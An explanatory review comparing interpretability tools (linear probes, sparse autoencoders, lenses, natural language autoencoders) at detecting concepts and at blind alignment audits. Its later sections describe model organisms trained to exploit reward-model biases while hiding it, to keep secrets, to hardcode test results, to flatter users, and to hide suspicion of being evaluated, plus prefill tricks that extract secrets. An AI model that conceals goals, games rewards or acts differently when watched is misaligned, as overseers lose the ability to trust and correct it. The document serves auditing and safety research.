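Labels define the categories a researcher wants to find, which may differ from the ones the network uses. Someone has to decide whether "dog" includes wolves, and a probe can learn either definition if the activations contain enough information, even if the network uses neither. In the chess study, probes trained on correct labels scored 0.89 at predicting castling rights from a model with random weights, which had learned nothing about castling. The probes could do this because castling rights correlate with the move number and the format of the transcript.

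The same labels can also give different directions. In the earlier example with noisy labels, logistic regression found the direction that reads out French, while the mean difference found the direction that writes it. Researchers face a counterpart to splitting when they choose whether to label "deception" as one concept or to label concealment and lying under pressure separately. The poor transfer of deception probes suggests that the single label may cover several things the network represents differently.

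In supervised classification, the person who writes the labels chooses the units, rather than the algorithm. This makes the choice easier to inspect, and anyone can measure the probe's errors against the labels. But the network may not use those categories, even if the error rate is low. Lenses also depend on units that people chose. The logit lens gives the same readout every time because it has no random start, but its units are the tokens of a vocabulary fixed before the network was trained.

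## Which route best detects a concept that is already known?

A researcher who has labelled examples of a concept can compare the three routes directly. They can train a probe on the labels, use the labels to pick latents from an SAE, and build detectors from the network's output weights, then test which classifies new examples best. Probes have done best in most of these comparisons, but their margin depends a lot on how the researchers set up the alternatives.

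### Board games as an answer key

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) is the chess study mentioned earlier, in which the true state of the board is known. It used two small transformers, one trained on chess and one on Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, but the chess model still makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it presumably keeps track of the pieces. The true state of the chess board consists of 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the 12 types of piece on each of the 64 squares.

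The researchers scored SAEs in two ways, both based on F1. This combines precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage takes the F1 score of the best single latent for each property and averages these scores over all the properties. Board reconstruction can use several latents for each property. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent that was at least 95% precise for some property. On 1,000 other games, they marked a property as present whenever any of its latents was active, and calculated the F1 score of the resulting board.

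Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and three latents each respond to a different 30 of them with no false positives. Each latent alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, so its F1 is 0.46. Together they have a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
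| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The SAEs did much better at reconstruction than at coverage, which suggests that they often spread one property over several narrower latents. They still scored lower than the probes on both measures, even though the comparison favored them. The table gives the best results from more than 500 SAEs per game, and reconstruction uses labels to decide what each latent means. But some latents detected a pinned piece or a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and these scores don't measure that.

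### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

A linear probe can use any information in an activation that a weighted sum can extract, so an SAE adds little when clean labels are plentiful. An SAE is most likely to help when the data is poor, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to fit noise or accidental patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. To build each probe, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and with four other standard classifiers.

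Adding SAE probes to the available methods can lower test performance for someone who always picks the method with the best validation score. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.92 on the validation examples and logistic regression scores 0.91, but on the test examples they score 0.89 and 0.90. Picking the SAE probe then gives a test score of 0.89 instead of 0.90. In a comparison across 113 tasks, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

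| Problem with the data | What the researchers changed | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Imbalance | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shift | Test prompts translated or reworded, on eight tasks | Logistic regression better |

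The shift results are the most damaging because meaningful latents should carry over to new settings. One latent with the label "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent was most active on the English phrase and didn't respond to the French one at all, a limit that its label, written from English examples, didn't show.

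Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on a more practical problem, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks. The team expected sparse SAE probes to generalise better than an ordinary probe.

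The ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set well. An SAE probe with about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the lost accuracy came from the SAE's reconstruction. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUC fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that helps a probe generalise. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere, although Google DeepMind still released the larger Gemma Scope 2 collection that December.

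### A latent's name and its direction

Both of those tests used labelled examples to choose the latents. An SAE should be more convenient than that, because its latents already have names and a user can look one up. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works on two Gemma 2 models. It took 500 concepts at a time from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents and used GPT-4o-mini to write passages about each one. Every supervised method got 144 training examples per concept. The test set included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about finance, a hard negative could be a passage about a river bank.

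The benchmark also measures steering. A language model gives each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
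| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1, a new method from the same researchers, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA trains small additions to the network's weights.

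Choosing an SAE latent by its name gave poor detection, with an AUC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the latent that best separated the 144 labelled examples, the AUC rose to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method. Most of the problem was therefore wrong or overly vague names rather than the lack of a useful direction in the SAE. This is encouraging for SAEs, but less so for using them without labels, since picking the better latent required labelled examples.

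Even a score of 0.917 is unimpressive on this test, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using the network. The passages apparently contained enough telltale words to identify most concepts. AxBench is therefore good evidence that simple methods beat latents chosen by name, but weak evidence about how well any method detects an abstract concept.

### Steering with a named concept

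The linear probe was among the best detectors but close to the worst at steering, which fits the earlier distinction between the direction that reads a feature and the direction that writes it. Choosing SAE latents by their detection score didn't improve their steering either. Telling the model to mention the concept steered it best, with a larger lead on the 9B model.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs because of poor labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the posts' human-assigned tags as labels. For every latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. After removing rare tags and any latents with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as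 LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. Performance hardly changed when they didn't filter latents by their effect on the output, so a latent that predicted a tag well usually steered towards it too.

The reply shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well. But a user normally starts with a concept and needs a latent for it, whereas this method starts with all the latents and keeps the best matches. AxBench's 500 concepts were not filtered this way. Jørgensen and Hansen also say they improve on AxBench by tuning the steering strength separately for each latent, but according to Wu and colleagues, AxBench already did this for every concept. The higher scores therefore more likely come from the better labels and the selection of pairs.

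Two other comparisons tested control over specific variables instead of free text. Makelov and colleagues' supervised dictionary covers sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". The dictionary has a vector for each labelled property of a sentence, such as which name comes first. SAEs found interpretable features for this task, but editing them controlled the model less well than editing the supervised vectors. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) includes a contest to find the part of an activation that holds a given variable, and researchers check each answer by patching that part. A supervised method that learns the relevant directions did best, and SAE latents did no better than individual neurons.

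### A dictionary from the unembedding matrix

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) uses direct decoding to build a dictionary of concepts from the unembedding matrix alone, without any text, labels or training. Each token has a row of numbers in this matrix, and the method keeps only the sign of each number. It finds tokens with similar sign patterns and clusters them into groups. The neighbours of "France", for example, split into words for Paris and the names of other countries. Each group becomes a concept, defined by the entries whose signs its tokens share.

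An activation's score for a concept is the share of those entries that have the expected sign. If the concept's pattern is (+, −, +, +) and the activation has (2.1, −0.3, −0.8, 0.5) in those entries, three of the four signs match and the score is 0.75. In practice, the method subtracts an average activation before comparing signs.

It is surprising that this works, since nothing in a transformer's design singles out individual entries of the residual stream. Training seems to create the pattern. In a related test using activations, all 175 chosen concepts passed the detection threshold on trained copies of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 4B, but none did on copies with random weights.

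Nalagatla and colleagues compared the dictionary with an SAE of about the same size by fitting a logistic probe to the k entries that best separated each class. They used four datasets, covering news topics, encyclopedia categories, languages and occupations.

| Entries used (k) | SAE accuracy | Unembedding dictionary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.936 |
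| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

The SAE's best single latent was clearly better than the unembedding dictionary's best single entry, but the difference disappeared once the probe could combine 50 entries. This makes sense because the dictionary has no single entry for "sports article", so a probe has to add up many related words about sport. At layer 5, the dictionary did worse than the SAE at every k, by up to 7 percentage points. Lenses have the same weakness in early layers.

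This is a remarkable result for a dictionary that takes almost no compute, but it comes from four datasets on one model, and the comparison didn't include an ordinary linear probe. In a separate test on toxic prompts that did include linear probes, Nalagatla and colleagues used labels to weight the signs of the activations, without the unembedding dictionary. This method had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 across eight models. Linear probes did slightly better, at 0.91 to 0.95, so the signs alone carry most of the information a probe uses for this concept.

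### Are the contests fair?

Researchers who compare methods can put more effort into one of them without meaning to. Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology. The SAE probes used each latent's highest value across the prompt, and the baseline used the highest value of each raw activation entry. This baseline is weak because individual entries aren't natural units of meaning.

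Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and taking the highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baseline a comparable advantage, a probe that learns how to weight each token, and the SAEs' share of wins dropped to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team describes a repeated pattern in which early gains for SAEs vanished once they searched seriously for a strong baseline. The team had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the negative result more credible.

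Other choices favoured the probes. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to clean their data before the comparison. A latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and generalised worse. The team thinks it could have found the problem without SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues did find a similar problem by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading the passages that scored highest.

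Wrong labels can also make a good detector look worse than it is. In a widely used dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent often flagged ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

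Small differences between scores often mean little. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random directions came within a few points of trained ones at detecting a concept with one latent. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing accuracy that wasn't statistically significant. Smith and colleagues suspect that their setup was too noisy to separate different ways of training SAEs on chat data. In the unembedding test, changing only the average that the method subtracts narrowed the gap at k = 1 from 5.9 percentage points to 1.8 on two of the datasets. Steering scores also include the judge's errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that clearly matched the target concept but got a concept score of 0, though their small trial with students found no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over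 another.

Researchers who repeat an experiment with a new random seed usually retrain only the probe, because training an SAE takes so much compute. Yet the seed strongly affects which latents an SAE learns, and the main results of the 113-task study, the harmful-request test and AxBench all relied on Gemma Scope, whose SAEs share a single seed. The Llama experiments used a different collection of SAEs, which makes it less likely that the negative results are peculiar to Gemma Scope. But they don't show how much a score would change if the same SAE were retrained with a new seed.

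Supporters of SAEs object more basically that a labelled task is the wrong test for a tool meant for exploration. They are right that nobody needs an algorithm to discover a concept when the concept and examples of it are already available. Smith and colleagues add that even a perfect SAE might have no compact description of "harmful intent", because the network may not represent it as one concept. An SAE that loses to a probe on these tasks may therefore still have found real features, but the results do show that someone who needs a detector for a known concept should normally start with a probe. They don't settle whether SAEs are worth using when auditors don't know what they are looking for.

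### Labels, cost and accuracy

The accuracy figures below come from different tests, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

| Method | Labels for a new concept | Computing cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or mean difference | 144 examples in AxBench | One small fit per concept, then a weighted sum per token | AUC of 0.94 in AxBench |
| SAE latent chosen by name | None | Very expensive to train, then about the same as a probe for one JumpReLU latent | AUC of 0.695 in AxBench |
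| SAE latents chosen with labels | 144 examples in AxBench | The same training cost, plus a search for the best latents | AUC of 0.92 in AxBench; 94% correct with 50 latents in the unembedding test |
| Unembedding dictionary | Enough to choose and weight its entries | No training and no text needed to build it | 95% correct with 50 entries in the unembedding test |
| Asking a language model | None | An extra model call for every text | AUC of 0.93 in AxBench |

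An SAE's training cost covers all its latents, whereas supervised detectors need examples for each concept, but those examples are inexpensive even for thousands of concepts. AxBench's synthetic examples cost less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept, so the examples for 16,000 concepts cost less than $140. Wu and colleagues trained and released supervised dictionaries of that size. Adding another concept doesn't require retraining the rest. However, somebody has to supply the list of concepts, and Wu and colleagues took theirs from the labels of an SAE.

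## Which route reveals behaviour that nobody has labelled?

Supporters of SAEs, lenses and verbalizers prefer to see these methods judged on open-ended investigation, where nobody knows in advance what to label. But to score an investigation, someone has to know the right answer. Researchers therefore usually use model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour, and test whether an investigator who hasn't been told about the behaviour can find it.

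### A blind audit

The best-known blind audit uses a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and the chatbot can learn to exploit that network's mistakes. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Marks's team trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

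To win, an auditor must discover that the model has learned about these biases and is exploiting them. Noticing a symptom, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, is not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded, but people can play only once because afterwards they know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% would include at least one win about 75% of the time, but someone would then have to pick out the correct report. The 13%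 and 42% rates may be somewhat high because the team also used this game to develop the agents.

Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, but their contributions were hard to separate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the synthetic documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mostly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. That is still useful to a developer who owns the data, but much less so if the auditor can't see the data or if no particular documents are responsible for the behaviour.

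### The same audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried the audit with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer that learns to describe activations by reconstructing them. They trained both the NLA and a new SAE on generic text only. According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

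In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented exploiting reward models. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any version of the test.

The NLA sometimes named the Oxford study, which did not appear in the text used to train it as an NLA. It could do this because it started as a copy of the model under audit, which had been trained on text about the study. The NLA may therefore have decoded the motive from the activation, or it may have decoded only the chocolate and filled in the rest from its own weights. Either would help an auditor find the motive, but only the first would show that the audited model was representing it at that moment.

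Earlier work also helped the researchers choose where to look. It had located a latent for reward-model bias just before the midpoint of the network, so they trained the NLA there. Explanations from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through covered individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rules gave such evidence too little weight.

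Training data remains very valuable when it is available. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there, but the NLA did help them.

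### English questions answered in Russian

The most convincing case is a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one such prompt, and its explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker even before "vodka", the only word in the prompt that might have suggested this. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

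They then checked five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all of them, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model started writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the user's "real" language. They later found training data that fitted this description.

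This is strong evidence because the explanations led to a prediction about something outside the network, and that prediction could easily have been wrong. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the switching. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it's hard to imagine what question would have led a supervised method to the same observation. That seems a little too strong, since a reply in Russian is a fairly good hint to build a probe for the user's native language. But somebody would have had to think of building that probe, and the NLA also showed how early the idea about the user's native language appeared.

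### Secrets that a prompt can extract

When researchers plant the behaviour themselves, the strongest competitor is often a clever prompt. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created models that keep a secret, which is a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. Other researchers later tested verbalizers on these models. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, guessed the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of one method.

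One method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to make the model write the user's next message, since its training in secrecy applied mainly to its own replies. These two methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The logit lens and SAEs did worse than these methods, but better than a baseline in which the auditor saw only the exchange. Nearly every method failed on the hidden word when the auditor asked about it directly.

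Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain nothing about the secret to read. The tools did better on ordinary questions that the model has to use the secret to answer. As a control, they ran the same tools on the original model, before it had learned any secrets. The results did not help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools were therefore detecting something specific to the models trained to keep secrets.

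In an earlier draft, white-box methods, which use a model's internals, were unrealistically effective at finding the hidden word. The training data for two of the three kinds of model consisted almost entirely of conversations that depended on the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat.

### Planted rules and the elicitation confounder

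An auditor with an SAE may discover a model's secret that an auditor without one misses, even if the SAE provided no insight into the model's internals. If anyone could have elicited the secret by starting the model's reply with "because", the second auditor may simply have prompted the model badly. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder.

They also put a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the examples the auditor has already seen, V the model's own explanation and W the output of the tool. For the best possible auditor,

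gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool gives about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation correctly describes its rule, the auditor can already work out every decision, so I is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. A fair test of white-box tools must therefore control how informative the model's explanations are.

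Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Every input had ten fields, and each model's hidden rule used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to explain a false rule based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

GPT-5.1 then received ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus one tool's output on those inputs, and proposed a rule to explain the decisions. GPT-4.1 used this rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

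| Added to the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Models that explain truthfully | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

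Gradient attribution measures how much the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if you slightly changed the words of each field. This method and a related one, relevance patching, improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points when the model's explanations were absent or false. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best.

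Zhong and colleagues also examined what affected the tools' scores. In the car scenario, 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which field it was scoring, and only about 2% on whether the rule used that field. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The lens could show that the prompt mentioned the car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision. As discussed earlier, a network may not use information that someone can decode from it.

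The accuracy figures understate how well the gradient methods found the right fields. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score for identifying the fields in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. GPT-5.1 still had to guess the exact thresholds from ten examples, which limited the gain in accuracy. Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent work for about 25 hours on improving the method. The best of the 78 variants it tested was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

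Pando tests only part of what an auditor does. GPT-5.1 was given all ten fields and the two possible answers, so it searched a short list rather than looking for an unknown kind of behaviour. It also couldn't choose its own test inputs. The SAEs and transcoders came from Gemma Scope, which predates the planted rules, so they may have had no latents suited to those rules.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

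A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better. Developers can count how often it mentions this suspicion, but a model may stop mentioning it and still have it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore searched for signs of suspicion in NLA explanations of 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

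Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers could only test whether they moved in the expected direction. The figures generally fell when Claude rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. They also rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and fell when they steered it away. However, in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it. Even explanations of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion.

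In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to label its own responses with the symbol § whenever it believed someone was evaluating it. They used about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a family of models that do this. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of responses normally and in 94% when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. When the system prompt said it wasn't, the rate was close to zero on every dataset they tested.

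The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. They built all of these from the original Qwen, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method, measured just before the model started reasoning.

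| Test set | Best probe | Best lens readout | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

None of the methods beat chance consistently. All three failed on Triggers, which, like EvalAwareBench, is meant for studying this kind of awareness. The results on BBH are hard to interpret, because whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. The table also makes the methods look better than they are, because it shows the versions that turned out best. Another lens readout had a median of 0.53. Without the oracle's special training, the best of the same 18 readouts had a median of 0.58, so the training added little.

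The symbol tended to appear on prompts that looked like exam questions, which the original Qwen had also commented on, but it did not match the original's comments about a user's intention to test it. Donnelly and colleagues studied one model and did not test NLAs, so their results don't contradict the Claude findings. The NLA figures also compare how common suspicion is in different groups of transcripts, which a noisy measure can do reasonably well, while Donnelly and colleagues had the harder task of predicting what the model would do on each prompt.

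### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They installed each behaviour using either example conversations or synthetic documents about it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and got ten guesses each time.

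With ordinary chat alone, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write varied openings for plain text, which the target completed without its chatbot formatting. A similar tool that wrote the start of the target's replies reached 52%, and one that had the target write the user's messages reached 53%. None of these tools used the target's internals.

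White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the auditor did almost four points worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone. Activation oracles were among the better tools. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any kind of model.

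Some of these failures came from the auditor. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE gave a useful clue by showing latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another tool steered models towards honesty, but they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads, and success fell to 22.3%. A stronger auditor might make better use of the same outputs, so these scores depend on the auditor as well as the tool.

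### Why a tool can solve a case and fail a benchmark

A successful case study can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of how often a tool helps. In *AuditBench*, one of the document-trained models is sceptical of laws that regulate AI. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. Latents about AI governance led the auditor to ask about AI policy, which exposed the bias. But SAEs barely helped on average, and even on this model, activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and two of the prompting tools in 15.

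Investigators can also check a lead before believing it, which many benchmarks don't allow. In one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph then confirmed that Claude had calculated the answer early and relied on it more than on the tool's result.

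With checks like these, a method that often gives false leads may still be worth using, because a false lead only wastes some time. But in the evaluation-awareness test, the method's score was the prediction, so every error counted against the method. A method can therefore be good at suggesting hypotheses but too unreliable to use as an alarm.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. In Pando, a simple program that used no model internals averaged the predictions of decision trees that fitted the ten examples. It predicted 77.1% of decisions for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, while relevance patching scored 79.7% and 78.7%. Much of relevance patching's advantage over GPT-5.1 alone may therefore have come from making up for GPT-5.1's poor use of the examples. However, the program relied on the fact that the rules were decision trees, which an auditor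 of a real model wouldn't know. Case studies often have no baseline. A search for training examples with prompts and replies in different languages might have found the fault in Opus 4.6's data without an NLA.

Planted behaviours may also be a poor guide to real ones, because planting them can damage the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models. On ordinary chat, they achieved 86% of the original Gemma's score, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from Gemma's. Retraining them on the same rules by a different method undid much of this damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. This is only a correlation, but the original benchmark may have underestimated the lens.

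A behaviour isn't always easier to find in a model that training has damaged less. Wang and colleagues also trained models to make medical decisions biased by the patient's race or gender, such as giving Asian patients lower doses. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability.
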